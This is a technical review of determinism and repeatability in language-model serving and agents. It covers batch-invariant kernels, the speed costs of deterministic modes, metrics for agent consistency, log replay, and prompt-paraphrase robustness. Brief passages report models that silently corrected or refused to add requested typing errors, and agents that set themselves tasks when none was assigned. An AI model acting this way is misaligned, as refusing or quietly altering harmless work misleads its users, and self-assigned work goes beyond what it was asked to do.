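Thinking Machines Lab points out that the server itself may be deterministic, in that it would return the same results if it received exactly the same requests from all its users at the same times. But no user knows or controls what the others send, so the variation is unpredictable to each user. The variation also isn't specific to GPUs, since kernels on other processors can depend on the batch size too.

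### Making the kernels batch-invariant

The simplest remedy is to process one request at a time, which is practical for a small experiment on a private server but wastes most of a GPU's capacity. Batch invariance offers a way to keep the batches. A kernel is batch-invariant if a request's numerical result doesn't depend on which or how many other requests are in the batch. He and colleagues changed three kinds of kernel to achieve this:

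- **Normalization** rescales the numbers that represent each token. The batch-invariant kernel always gives a token's whole row of numbers to one processor. When the batch is small, some processors are idle, but the kernel doesn't split the row to keep them busy.
- **Matrix multiplication** accounts for most of the arithmetic. Standard libraries choose among many ways to divide the work, depending on the shape of the matrices. The batch-invariant kernel uses a single way for every shape. He and colleagues estimate the loss at about 20% compared with Nvidia's standard library, but Gond and colleagues measured a 63% lower peak speed for these kernels on one of the matrix multiplications in Llama 3.1 8B.
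- **Attention** is the hardest, because it adds up contributions from the entire preceding text, and a long text needs several processors. A standard kernel might divide 1,000 tokens into four equal pieces of 250, and choose a different number of pieces when the load changes. The batch-invariant kernel fixes the size of the pieces instead, giving three of 256 tokens and one of 232 whatever the load.

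In a test by He and colleagues, Qwen3-8B answered 1,000 requests with about 100 tokens each. The standard version of vLLM, another widely used open-source serving program, took 26 seconds. Their first deterministic version took 55 seconds, and an improved attention kernel reduced this to 42. They had done little to optimize the code, so further work might make the deterministic version faster.

### What vLLM and SGLang offer

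An early edition of vLLM's *Reproducibility* said that a live service could not give reproducible results, because nobody could make the scheduling of incoming requests predictable. With batch invariance, the schedule no longer affects the result, and the current edition says this is the only option for a live service. Someone who runs a fixed set of requests offline can instead make the scheduling deterministic by turning off one feature, which avoids the slower kernels that batch invariance needs.

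vLLM's batch-invariant mode is still in beta, according to *Batch Invariance*. It works on fairly recent Nvidia GPUs and some AMD and Intel hardware, and the developers have tested it on models including DeepSeek-V3.1, the Qwen3 family and OpenAI's open gpt-oss models. Users turn it on with one setting, and requests with a fixed seed should then return exactly the same output each time, even at a temperature of 0.7.

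SGLang's *Deterministic Inference* describes a similar mode that works with three attention kernels. LMSYS announced the mode in *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), which reports tests on Qwen3-8B with 50 trials each. In normal mode, the same prompt at different batch sizes gave three or four distinct outputs, and one test with prompts that shared a long opening gave up to 18. In deterministic mode, every test gave only one. The mode slowed inference by an average of 34% with two of the kernels, and LMSYS recommended it mainly for debugging and reproducibility.

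Fixed kernels alone don't make sampling reproducible, because a request must also get the same random numbers each time. In an ordinary server, those numbers may change if the request moves to another position in the batch. To prevent this, SGLang derives them from the request's own seed, which is 42 unless the user sets another. But in late 2026, Xin and colleagues found that SGLang's seeded outputs changed in all 20 of their tests in which another request in the batch used greedy decoding or top-p. The outputs stayed the same when every request used plain temperature sampling. An experimenter who shares a server may therefore lose reproducibility because of other users' settings.

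Other failures depend on the hardware. *Investigating Flaky `test_eagle_dp`*, by the developer monishver11, describes an intermittent failure of a vLLM test on Nvidia L4 GPUs. With batch invariance on and temperature at zero, the model should produce the same output with or without speculative decoding, in which a smaller model drafts tokens for the larger one to check, but the outputs sometimes differed. Users should therefore run a repetition test on their own hardware, with the features they intend to use. SGLang includes commands for this, and a successful test reports one unique output.

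These modes are only available to people who run an open model themselves or choose a host that has turned one on. Customers of a closed model can't replace the provider's kernels.

### What determinism costs in 2026

Later measurements found larger slowdowns than the SGLang announcement reported, particularly for larger models. Zhao and colleagues tested vLLM's batch-invariant mode in August 2026 on Qwen3-235B-A22B, DeepSeek-V3 and Hy3, and found that it reduced the number of tokens generated per second by up to 74%. In November 2026, Xin and colleagues compared the deterministic modes of SGLang and vLLM with their standard settings on Qwen3-30B-A3B and Llama 3.1 70B. SGLang's mode took 1.6 to 6.3 times as long per output token, and vLLM's took 2.8 to 10.3 times as long. Some of the highest ratios come from overloaded servers whose queues kept growing, which exaggerates the effect of any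 slowdown.

The slowdown also affects users who don't need determinism. In a test by Gond and colleagues, SGLang generated a total of 931 tokens per second across 11 simultaneous requests. When one of the 11 required a deterministic result, the whole batch had to use the slower kernels and the total fell to 415 tokens per second.

The paper's own system, LLM-42, limits the slowdown to requests that need reproducible output. It generates tokens with the fast standard kernels, then recomputes them in groups of a fixed size so the order of addition is always the same. If the recomputed tokens match, the system releases them to the user. Otherwise, it returns to the last matching token and continues from there. In the example with 11 requests, LLM-42 generated 911 tokens per second. Recomputing takes relatively little time because the GPU can check many known tokens in parallel, and more than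 half of the requests never needed a correction.

CoRun, the system by Zhao and colleagues, keeps most of the standard kernels but gives every batch the same shape. It processes each prompt alone, then generates tokens in a batch of 256 places, filling empty places with dummy entries. This works well on a busy server but badly on a quiet one, where most places are empty. Zhao and colleagues support the guarantee of matching outputs with a proof, but they tested it on only 32 prompts per model, with at most eight tokens per answer.

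BlockLock, by Qi and colleagues, also fixes the shape of the computation but still processes several prompts together, and it requires the batch size to stay the same across the runs being compared. Detent, by Xin and colleagues, fixes the choice of kernels in advance for a particular workload. Many fast kernels are already batch-invariant, and results vary because the server switches between them as the load changes. In 26 tests, most of which changed the surrounding batch or the stored text, standard SGLang altered the results for Llama 3.1 70B in nine, while Detent and the existing deterministic modes altered none.

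| Method | Date | Models tested | Measured speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines Lab's kernels | September 2025 | Qwen3-8B | 42 to 55 seconds, against 26 by default |
| SGLang's deterministic mode, measured by LMSYS | September 2025 | Qwen3-8B | 34% slower on average |
| LLM-42, by Gond and colleagues | January 2026 | Llama 3.1 8B | 3% higher median response time when 2% of requests are deterministic |
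| vLLM's batch-invariant mode, measured by Zhao and colleagues | August 2026 | Qwen3-235B-A22B, DeepSeek-V3, Hy3 | Up to 74% fewer tokens per second |
| CoRun, by Zhao and colleagues | August 2026 | Qwen3-235B-A22B, DeepSeek-V3, Hy3 | 15% to 324% more tokens per second than vLLM's batch-invariant mode |
| BlockLock (row version), by Qi and colleagues | November 2026 | Five models from 4 to 14 billion parameters | 0.5% to 0.8% slower than ordinary PyTorch batching |
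| Detent, by Xin and colleagues | November 2026 | Qwen3-30B-A3B, Llama 3.1 70B | 4% to 17% more time per output token |

The figures aren't directly comparable, because the studies used different models, workloads and baselines. Each team also tested its own system under conditions that suited it. For example, Qi and colleagues found that their imitation of CoRun took more than three times as long as ordinary batching, but they used small groups of requests and CoRun is meant for busy servers. Still, the newer results suggest that much of the slowdown from the current modes is avoidable. If Detent's figures hold up elsewhere, exact repetition within one installation might soon reduce speed by 10% or 20% rather than by a factor of two or more.

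### Computing in 32 bits

Yuan and colleagues propose reducing the rounding errors instead of fixing the order of addition. With 32-bit numbers, the order still changes, but the scores shift so little that two tokens rarely swap ranks. But 32-bit computation takes about twice the memory and time of bfloat16.

LayerCast stores a model's weights in bfloat16 and converts them to 32-bit one layer at a time, just before the computation that needs them. This uses 34% less memory than a fully 32-bit model, but it still requires the slower 32-bit arithmetic. Its developers tested it with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on two and four A100 GPUs at three batch sizes. On AIME'24, LayerCast scored 43.3% in all six configurations, while bfloat16 scores ranged from 36.7% to 53.3%. The bfloat16 scores averaged about 46%, so LayerCast was more repeatable but not more accurate in this test.

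LayerCast doesn't guarantee identical output. With it, accuracy on MATH500 was 86.8% on two GPUs and 86.6% on four, and the text still diverged on up to 3.4% of problems. Batch-invariant kernels make output exactly repeatable within one installation, but that guarantee doesn't extend to different hardware. Higher precision makes output nearly repeatable, and most of that repeatability remained across the GPU types and counts that Yuan and colleagues tried. A bank that must reproduce last week's decision on the same server would probably want batch invariance, whereas a researcher who wants others to get similar results on their own machines may benefit more from 32-bit computation.

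### What exact repetition leaves out

Even bitwise determinism, in which every digit of every score repeats, applies only to a particular installation. vLLM guarantees reproducible results only on the same hardware and vLLM version. Zhao and colleagues exclude changes in GPU type, kernel version, number format and number of GPUs from their guarantee, because each can change the arithmetic. Detent's output can also change when the operator retunes it for a different workload. An operator who wants to reproduce an agent's decision months later therefore has to keep the software, settings, tool results and model weights, and have access to the same type of GPU.

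Determinism makes an agent's robustness to wording easier to test, although it doesn't make the agent robust. If an evaluator changes only the wording of a request and a deterministic agent makes a different decision, a single pair of runs is enough to show that the new wording caused the change.

But the cause may be trivial, since rewording a prompt changes the numbers throughout the calculation and can tip a near tie as arbitrarily as a busier server would. Repeating a deterministic run 100 times gives no more information than running it once, so it can't show whether the agent chose "escalate" by a wide margin or a tiny one. With sampling, an evaluator can estimate the margin by using a different seed for each run. SGLang's deterministic mode supports this, so another person with the same installation could reproduce the whole set of decisions.

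## Measuring whether an agent repeats its decisions

An agent usually calls its model several times before it decides, and each call includes the results of the earlier ones. A small difference near the start can therefore change everything the model reads afterward, so tests that compare answers to single questions can't measure how often an agent repeats its decisions.

### How one token changes a decision

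*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) follows a customer-service agent through a refund dispute, treating each action as a single token for simplicity. At one step, the model assigns a probability of 0.637 to looking up the order, 0.202 to escalating the case, 0.142 to asking the customer a question and 0.019 to denying the request. With greedy decoding, the agent looks up the order every time, but with sampling at temperature 1, it does something else in about 36% of runs.

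The chosen action determines what the model reads next. An agent that looks up the order might learn that the parcel never arrived and approve the refund, while one that escalates immediately never sees that record. Hydari and Iqbal also describe a data agent whose database query selects "active" customers in one run and "active" or "pending" customers in another. The two queries differ by only a few tokens, but every later step uses a different list of customers.

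Runs that diverge can also converge again. If two triage runs check the sanctions list and the customer profile in opposite orders, they end up with the same evidence and will often make the same decision. This is one reason decisions repeat more often than trajectories.

Live tools add variation between runs because the same call can return a different result if someone edits a web page, a database row changes or a service times out. Fixing the random seed does not prevent this. If an agent consults three live sources and each has an independent 2% chance of changing between runs, the agent will receive different evidence in about 6% of pairs of runs, even if the model behaves identically.

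### Setting up the test

To measure the agent alone, the experimenter first has to make the tools behave the same way in every run. Yagubyan used ten simulated tools that always return the same output for the same input, covering contacts, email, calendars and similar office work. *SaaS-Bench* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead uses 23 real open-source business applications, restores each one to a saved state before every run, and locks its software version, configuration and starting data. This is closer to real work but takes far more effort.

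An easier option is to record the tool results from one run and return them in later runs. This requires a rule for calls that the recording doesn't cover, such as stopping the run and counting it as a divergence.

Simulated tools can accept actions that real ones would reject. In *Same Patient, Different Order*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested agents on MedAgentBench, a benchmark in which an agent reads patient records and orders tests or medication. The benchmark reports success for any order in a readable format, without sending it to the record server. In some runs, the agent sent its orders to an address that the real server would have rejected. A live server would have returned an error and the agent might have tried again, so its trajectory would have been different.

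The experimenter then runs each task several times with everything else fixed. Three runs are usually too few to reveal an uncommon decision. If an agent makes a minority decision in 10% of runs, there is a 73% chance that three runs will all miss it, and it takes 29 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

A repeatability test should also record failed runs. In the July 2026 test of GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, Khatchadourian scheduled 600 runs in groups of three and found that ten lacked a valid record. Each was in a different group, so the analysis excluded ten groups, or 30 runs. Long or difficult cases may fail more often than easy ones, and dropping them would then make the agent look more repeatable than it is.

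Finally, the experimenter compares the runs at several levels: the decision, the tools called, their arguments and the text. In the same July 2026 test, the most common sequence of tool names accounted for 69.4% of repeats for GPT-5.6 Terra and 66.9% for Claude Sonnet 5. When the arguments also had to match, these shares fell to 51.5% and 45.0%, even though the decisions rarely differed. The most common result always occurs at least once, so with three runs the share can't fall below 33%, and 45.0% is close to that minimum.

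These comparisons require a rule for when two calls are the same, and an agreement score means little without that rule. For example, two requests that list the same parameters in a different order are equivalent, and a timestamp usually doesn't matter. When Bellibatlu and colleagues checked whether runs had ordered different things, they ignored the readable label that accompanies a medical code. Counting it would have produced differences in three of their four test conditions instead of one.

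### Scoring the runs

Suppose a triage agent handles the same alert three times:

| Run | Tool calls, in order | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | sanctions check, customer profile, risk score | escalate |
| 2 | customer profile, sanctions check, risk score | escalate |
| 3 | sanctions check, customer profile, risk score, risk score | escalate |

Khatchadourian's software scores such runs with three all-or-nothing measures. Decision determinism is the share of cases in which every run ends in the same decision. Action determinism is the share in which every run uses the same set of tools, ignoring order and repetition. Signature determinism also requires the same order and number of calls. The runs for the alert above meet the first two criteria but not the third.

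Yagubyan's tool sequence similarity gives partial credit. For each pair of runs, it counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one sequence of tool names into the other, and divides by the length of the longer sequence:

similarity = 1 − edits / length of the longer sequence

Runs 1 and 2 differ by two substitutions out of three calls, which gives a similarity of 0.33. Runs 1 and 3 differ by one insertion out of four, which gives 0.75, and runs 2 and 3 score 0.50. The average similarity is 0.53, even though all three runs made the same checks and reached the same decision.

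Argument consistency compares the inputs to the calls. At each step, it divides the number of name-and-value pairs that two runs share by the number of distinct pairs across both. If one run searches the inbox for "budget" and the other searches it for "Q1 budget", they share one pair (the folder) out of three, so they score 0.33. Because the measure matches calls by position, an extra call early in one run can lower the score at every later step.

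An evaluator also has to choose how to summarize the runs, because valid measures can give different results for the same set. If an agent escalates an alert in four of five runs, the decision isn't unanimous, the most common decision has an 80% share, and six of the ten possible pairs of runs agree (60%).

Unanimity depends on the number of runs. Khatchadourian calculates that an agent that makes a minority decision in 10% of runs is unanimous in 73% of three-run tests but only 43% of eight-run tests. Its expected pairwise agreement is 82% in both. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore recommend reporting pairwise disagreement, which other researchers can compare with their own results even if they used a different number of runs.

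Averages over many cases can hide the ones that matter. In Khatchadourian's records, Qwen 2.5 7B had the same average agreement for decisions and for tool sequences, 99.625%. In one case, all eight runs ended in "auto-fix", but only seven called the tool that applies the fix. The eighth stopped after validating the fix, so the log contains a decision to repair the data but no repair. In another case, the tool sequences matched but one decision differed, which offset the first case and made the two averages equal.

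Pass-or-fail scores can hide differences in what an agent does from run to run. Bellibatlu and colleagues ran Llama 3.1 8B five times on each of 50 clinical tasks at temperature 0.7. In 43 tasks the model placed an order in at least one run, and in all 43 the orders differed between runs. In 26 it placed orders in some runs but not others, and in 28 the orders it did place had different values, doses or tests from one run to another. In 22 of the 43, the benchmark marked all five runs as failures, so the score showed no variation. The model was small and compressed and passed only 18% of runs, so these rates probably don't apply to stronger models.

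### Succeeding every time

The measure pass^k combines repetition with correctness. It is the probability that an agent succeeds in all of k runs of a task. If each run succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then

pass^k = p^k

If an agent has a 90% chance of success on each run and the runs are independent, it will succeed in all of five runs 59% of the time (pass^5 = 0.9^5) and in all of ten runs 35% of the time. To succeed in all five runs 90% of the time, it would need a success rate of 97.9% per run.

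The older measure, pass@k, is the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds, or 1 − (1 − p)^k. For the same agent and five runs, it is 99.999%. Pass@k is useful to a programmer who can test five attempts and keep one that works, but pass^k is more relevant to a bank that acts on whatever its agent decides.

For a set of tasks, the evaluator has to calculate pass^k for each task and then average the results. *cua-speedrun* (2026) ran GPT-6 Astra, at low reasoning effort, five times on 50 computer tasks from the benchmark OSWorld. The agent earned full credit in all five runs on 40 tasks, in four runs on four tasks, in one run on one task and in no runs on five tasks. It succeeded in 86.8% of all runs. Raising that average to the fifth power would give a pass^5 of 49%, but the observed pass^5 is 40 out of 50, or 80%. The estimate is too low because 25 of the 33 failed runs came from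 the five tasks that the agent never completed.

An evaluator with more than k runs can use all of them to estimate pass^k. If c of n runs succeeded, the estimate is C(c, k) / C(n, k), the number of ways to choose k successful runs divided by the number of ways to choose any k runs. A task with four successes in five runs has an estimated pass^2 of 6/10, or 60%.

*Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency* (2026) describes pass^k as the closest existing measure of agent consistency but objects that it is binary, so it doesn't distinguish a run that went wrong at the last step from one that took a different path from the start. Pass^k also combines reproducibility with correctness, so an agent that wrongly dismisses the same alert every time scores zero even though it is perfectly reproducible.

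### Rerunning an agent and replaying its log

"Replay" can mean calling the model again or reading back what it returned the first time. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) presents a tool that does the second. The tool records the input and output whenever an agent calls its model, calls a tool or chooses its next step. In a full replay, the program receives the recorded output at each of these points, so it never calls the model.

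Chawla and Koul replayed six recorded failures 20 times each and got identical results every time. This confirms that the replay software works. The models in these recordings were simulated, but replays of a real model would also match because the software reproduces the recorded run. If an agent escalates an alert in 55% of runs and the log contains one of those runs, every replay will end in "escalate".

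A replay can show that the recorded responses, passed through the recorded program, lead to the recorded decision. It provides no evidence about how often the model would produce those responses again. *The Log is the Agent* (2026) states that its replays are deterministic because the software stores the responses, and it does not assume that the model would repeat them. The software finds each stored response by a code computed from the entire request, so changing one word of the prompt changes the code and the old response no longer matches.

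The names of replay features can mislead. *NovaFabric* (2026) describes a recorder with five replay modes. Its "exact" mode checks whether the record includes a fixed software environment and a seed for every call, but doesn't run anything. Even with both, a hosted model isn't guaranteed to produce the same output. An auditor who read that a run had passed "exact replay" could easily think the model had repeated its decision. The "mocked" mode does rerun the program, but with recorded model responses.

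*Causal Agent Replay* (2026) reports an action-match rate, which is how often a fresh call leads to the recorded action. A model running locally on one request at a time, with a fixed seed, matched the recorded actions exactly, but the rate for hosted models has to be measured.

Recorded responses are more useful for testing a change to the program. In one of Chawla and Koul's cases, a customer wanted to trade about $1,000 worth of stock, but the agent passed 1,000 to the trading tool as the number of shares, and the tool sold about $190,000 worth. To test a new safeguard, Chronicle returns the recorded model response containing the mistake, so that the same mistake reaches the tool every time. It then runs the revised tool and the next model call live. The test stops with an error if a recorded step occurs more or less often than before, but it doesn't detect a change in order if the counts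 stay the same.

Comparing logs also won't reveal a step that the recorder omits from every run. In September 2026, Khatchadourian ran Qwen 3.5 and Granite 4.1 3B on small accounting tasks and then deleted the first tool call from all 48 records. Agreement between the trajectories remained perfect, because every record had the same gap. A check for required tools caught only half of the deletions. Comparing the records with a separate list, kept by the program that executed the tools, caught them all. The same process produced the records and the list, so an error that affected both would still have gone unnoticed.

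### Repeatable and often wrong

An earlier version of *Replayable Financial Agents*, dated March 2026, compares agents' repeatability with their accuracy. Khatchadourian reports 4,705 runs by seven models on three tasks: triaging transaction alerts, handling faulty data records and checking trades against portfolio rules. The experiment was designed for temperature zero, but the requests to Claude did not specify a temperature. The table shows the results for the alert task.

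| Model | Runs per alert | Same decision in every run | Same set of tools | Same tool order | Majority decision correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 8 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 38.0% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 8 | 86.0% | 100% | 92.0% | 34.8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3 | 68.0% | 88.0% | 66.0% | 52.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3 | 68.2% | 59.1% | 40.9% | 40.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3 | 82.0% | 100% | 44.0% | 33.3% |
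| Claude Opus 4 | 3 | 72.0% | 98.0% | 44.0% | 68.7% |

Qwen 2.5 7B repeated every decision but was right on only 38% of alerts, where random guessing among three labels would score about 33%. It chose "investigate" for 76% of the alerts. The program also used that label by default for unreadable answers, which may explain some of the perfect agreement. Claude Opus 4 was by far the most accurate model but repeated its decision on fewer alerts than Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-OSS 20B or Claude Sonnet 4.

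The small models were more repeatable than the large ones in this experiment, but it can't separate the effect of size from that of hosting. The two small models ran on local hardware with a fixed seed, while the large ones ran on their providers' servers, where other users' requests can alter the computed scores. The small models had eight runs per alert instead of three, which makes unanimity harder to achieve, so the difference would probably have been larger with equal numbers of runs.

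Across 21 model-task combinations, the correlation between decision determinism and accuracy was −0.11 (95% confidence interval −0.49 to 0.31), so the relationship could be moderately negative, moderately positive or absent. Khatchadourian calculates that reliably detecting a correlation this small would take at least 611 combinations, and interprets the result as "no evidence of a relationship" rather than evidence that there is none.

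A later version of the paper no longer reports the correlation of −0.11. It also removes the portfolio task, because its totals and labels were inconsistent, and keeps 2,957 runs on the other two tasks. The correlation isn't needed to show that consistency doesn't guarantee accuracy.

The March version also includes a stress test covering three disruptions: redeploying the model, feeding it faulty data and simulating a market shock. Khatchadourian measured only the baseline, on ten alerts, and projected the results for the disruptions. The projections include a fall from 100% to 87.5% for Claude Opus after redeployment and from 100% to 93.8% for Qwen 2.5 7B with faulty data. The later version omits the projections too, and citing them as measurements of robustness would be misleading.

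### Where trajectories diverge

Yagubyan made 1,140 runs with six models at temperature 1, the usual default. Tool sequence similarity averaged 0.87 (95% confidence interval 0.84 to 0.90), and argument consistency averaged 0.69 (0.64 to 0.74). GPT-4.1 mini scored highest on both measures, at 0.92 and 0.81 respectively. Llama 3.3 70B had the least similar tool sequences, at 0.71. All six models now have successors.

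Yagubyan concludes that agents learn stable procedures but vary in how they fill in the details. This may be right, but the two scores don't use the same scale. Changing one of three tool names lowers tool sequence similarity to 0.67, while changing one of two arguments lowers argument consistency to 0.33. Many of the arguments were also free text, such as the body of an email, which a model can word in many ways. The measures therefore probably account for some of the gap between 0.87 and 0.69.

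Task clarity affected argument consistency more than the choice of model did. Consistency averaged 0.52 on deliberately vague requests, such as "Get me ready for the investor call", and 0.72 on the others. A developer who wants more repeatable behavior might therefore start by making the instructions more specific.

When runs diverged, 60% of the first differences occurred in the first two steps. Yagubyan suggests monitoring agents by comparing their first two tool calls with those of a reference run, though this would miss the other 40% of divergences in Yagubyan's data. The tasks were also short, averaging 1.9 tool calls on the easy ones and 3.0 on the hard ones, so runs had few later steps at which to diverge. Most tasks in the benchmark by Shi and colleagues take more than 100 steps, and checking only the first two might catch very few divergences there.

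Argument consistency did not detectably correlate with correctness in this experiment (r = 0.12, p = 0.31), and Yagubyan calls the variation in arguments benign. That is plausible for office tasks, where "Alice" and "alice" find the same contact. In the clinical tests by Bellibatlu and colleagues, however, the arguments included drug doses. An evaluator should decide in advance which arguments can change the outcome and score those separately.

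The link Yagubyan found between similar tool sequences and correctness (r = 0.32) does not necessarily conflict with Khatchadourian's result. Yagubyan compared individual tasks, whose difficulty probably affects both similarity and correctness, while Khatchadourian compared averages over whole sets of cases, which removes most of that effect.

### Must every decision repeat?

In the March version, Khatchadourian argues that regulated firms need to be able to reproduce every decision. A bank examiner might select a flagged transaction and ask for proof that the system would classify it the same way again. An agent that was 80% accurate but repeated only half of its decisions would fail this test. Khatchadourian adds that such an agent's accuracy can't be validated. The paper therefore favors small, repeatable models for money-laundering alerts and requires a person to approve the decisions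 of larger ones.

An examiner needs a complete log, not a rerun, to find out which evidence the agent saw and what it did. A rerun could confuse matters, because the customer's data may have changed since the original decision.

Random errors don't make an agent's overall accuracy harder to measure. If an agent is right 80% of the time, a test on 1,000 new alerts estimates its accuracy with a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points, whether the agent makes the same errors in every run or makes them at random. Random errors do make it harder to predict which customers will be affected.

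The argument is strongest on fairness to individuals. If an agent escalates an alert in 55% of runs, whether the customer faces an investigation is close to a coin toss, and the log of a single run doesn't show this. Requiring identical reruns doesn't solve the problem, because the bank could comply by using deterministic software that repeats the same arbitrary decision every time. The bank would do better to run the agent several times on each alert and send those with divided results to a person.

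An agent can repeat its decisions consistently and still be inaccurate. Qwen 2.5 7B would pass the examiner's test with 38% accuracy. Khatchadourian acknowledges that a consistent wrong answer may be worse than an inconsistent one if reviewers miss it. The later version of the paper sets no universal threshold for agreement.

Timoneda and Vallejo Vera label texts for statistical analysis, so the overall pattern matters more to them than any single label. They set margins in advance for a replication's average performance, the spread of that performance, the share of labels that change and the results of the later analysis. In one of their tasks, on political advertising, three runs of Gemma 4 had F1 scores (a measure of labeling accuracy from 0 to 1) of 0.5128, 0.5124 and 0.5144. With a margin of two standard deviations, a new run would have to score between about 0.511 and 0.515. The model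 passes easily but labels the texts poorly, and Timoneda and Vallejo Vera warn that stable labels are not necessarily accurate.

When a margin is based on standard deviations, a less stable original result has a wider margin and is therefore easier to replicate. If the standard deviation had been 0.05, any score from about 0.41 to 0.61 would have counted as a success. A researcher could avoid this problem by choosing the margin according to how much the score could vary without changing the study's conclusion. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera partly address it by comparing the final regression coefficients, since a few changed labels on influential observations can alter a coefficient even if the F1 score barely changes.

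When an agent acts on individual cases, the margin for changed items matters most. *REFLEX with Jev for Efficient Selective Control in LLM Agents* (2026) compares two runs of the same baseline agent, built on a Qwen model, on 100 tasks at temperature zero. The success rate was 88% in the first run and 91% in the second. In the second run, the agent failed six tasks it had previously completed and completed nine it had previously failed, so the outcome changed on 15 tasks. A researcher estimating the overall success rate could reasonably accept this as a replication, while being suspicious of any three-point improvement based on a single run. If the tasks were 100 bank customers, the bank could not accept it, because 15 customers would have received a different result.

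## Changing the wording of the prompt

Developers often edit an agent's instructions, and users phrase the same request in different ways. Testing robustness to such changes is harder than testing reproducibility, because the tester first has to confirm that the new wording doesn't change the task.

### Changes that should not matter

The table lists the main kinds of change, with the triage agent as an example.

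| Change | Example | Why the decision should stay the same | When it may rightly change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formatting | "Amount: $500" becomes "AMOUNT - $500" | The content is identical | The layout carries meaning, as when a table becomes loose text and a number loses its column |
| Synonyms and rephrasing | "Client" replaces "customer" | Both words refer to the same person | The new word is broader, narrower or stricter |
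| Order of options or examples | "Escalate" moves from last to first in the list of labels | The list has no ranking | The order is itself an instruction, such as "apply the first rule that fits" |
| Role description | "You are a bank analyst" becomes "You are a compliance officer" | The rules for deciding are the same | The role implies different goals, powers or tolerance for risk |
| Translation | German instructions replace English ones | The rules are the same in both languages | A legal term has no exact equivalent, or "1.000" turns from one into one thousand |
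| Renamed tools or fields | "check_sanctions" becomes "tool_7" | The same program runs | The name was the model's only clue to what the tool does |

Replacing words with synonyms is probably the most common way to change the task by accident. *Binding Paraphrased Instructions to Encountered Objects in sLLM Agents under Partial Observability* (Kim, Song and colleagues, 2026) rewords instructions for a simulated household, such as "put a book in sidetable". In one version, the instruction is to put a novel in the end table, which is equivalent only if every book in the house is a novel. Kim and colleagues avoid this problem by designing each paraphrase to refer to a single object. But another version is the question "is the book in the sidetable yet?", and an agent could reasonably answer "no" without moving the book.

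Adding one rule can also change the task. *The Troy Moment* (2026) compares two prompts for agents facing impossible tasks. Both offered the same seven actions, including escalating to a human and stopping, but only one included a rule to stop if the tests were logically flawed. Without that rule, Anthropic's Fable model tended to escalate first and then stop. With it, Fable more often stopped without escalating first. An evaluator who treated the prompts as paraphrases would have mistaken this response to a new instruction for a lack of robustness.

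An evaluator can also make the opposite mistake and call an agent robust when the agent has missed a difference in meaning between prompts. In *Read and Ignore*, Kozachek and Srivastava (2026) gave agents the files of simulated public services, such as a hospital planning its ward staffing. With open-ended prompts such as "You have no assigned task.", nine models including GPT-4.1 mini produced a document or set themselves a task in 17% of runs. With the prompt "Have a look at the files and see what needs doing.", the figure was 19%. Most people would take the second prompt as a request for work, so the similar results should not count as evidence of robustness.

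### Writing paraphrases and checking them

A tester can guarantee that formatting variants are equivalent by generating them from fixed rules. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) treated a prompt as a series of fields, each with a descriptor (such as "Passage"), a separator (such as a colon) and a text. Their rules vary the separators, spacing, capitalization and numbering but never replace the descriptor with another word.

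Rewording usually requires a language model. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) used Qwen3.6-35B to write three rewrites of each of 108 templates for requests sent to an agent built on Qwen3-235B. Every rewrite kept the noun that identified the step. The experimenters stored the rewrites, so every version of the agent could receive the same wordings. Using a different model for the rewriting also makes the paraphrases less likely to favor the agent's own phrasing.

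A model used to rewrite prompts can fail to make the requested change. Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026) found in *AgentRobustBench* that stronger models, when asked to add realistic typing errors, tended to correct the errors silently or refuse to add them. They used the older GPT-4o mini for the typing errors and GPT-5 mini for the paraphrases. A tester therefore has to check that the model changed the wording and kept the meaning.

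Kim and colleagues also checked whether each model understood the synonyms. They showed it a synonym and the complete list of objects in the simulation, and asked which object the synonym meant. Models with 7 billion parameters chose correctly nearly 80% of the time, compared with 1.2% for random guessing. If a model passes this check but fails the task, the failure isn't due to vocabulary. The other 20% of cases are harder to interpret, since the error could come from either the model or a poor choice of synonym.

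For a triage agent, the most convincing way to check that two wordings describe the same task is probably to have experienced analysts triage the same alerts under each wording, without telling them the purpose. If their decisions differ systematically between wordings, the rewording has changed the task.

### Flip rate, spread and average

The flip rate is the share of cases in which the decision under a new wording differs from the decision under the original. The spread is the accuracy of the best wording minus that of the worst. A tester can also report the average accuracy over a sample of wordings, with its standard deviation.

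The spread in accuracy between wordings can be zero even when many individual decisions change. Suppose a triage agent handles the same 100 alerts under two wordings. It gets alerts 1 to 20 wrong under the first and alerts 21 to 40 wrong under the second. Its accuracy is 80% both times, so the spread is zero, but its decision changes on 40 alerts.

More generally, let a be the share of decisions that change from right to wrong, b the share that change from wrong to right, and c the share that change from one wrong decision to another. Then

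flip rate = a + b + c

loss of accuracy = a − b

*Evaluating LLM Robustness Under Domain-Specific Prompt Perturbations in Public Health Applications* (2026) found that one kind of prompt change altered about 19.5% of the answers from each of two models, Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4.1 Nano. Accuracy fell by 6 percentage points for Qwen and 8 for GPT. In both models, more than half of the changed answers therefore either offset each other's effect on accuracy or replaced one wrong answer with another.

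Flip rates can also be very low. In *The Paradox of Robustness* (2026), eight models, including GPT-5 Mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, had to approve or deny cases with and without an added emotional story. The decision changed in 194 of 6,734 pairs (2.9%), 88 toward approval and 106 toward denial. The models ran at a temperature of 0.7, so some of these flips were probably due to chance.

The spread tends to grow as the tester tries more wordings, because each new one may do better or worse than all the earlier ones. Sclar and colleagues estimated that going from 10 formats to 20 would raise the spread by at least five points on about 17% of tasks. A spread therefore means little unless the tester also reports the number of wordings. The average doesn't tend to grow in this way, but it can hide one very bad wording. That matters if customers write their own requests and the bank can't steer them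 away from that wording.

### One prompt is one draw

Suppose five equivalent wordings of a triage prompt have accuracies of 78%, 80%, 81%, 83% and 70%. The average is 78.4% and the standard deviation is 5 points. A paper that tests only one wording will report one of these five numbers, and its readers can't tell whether that number is typical.

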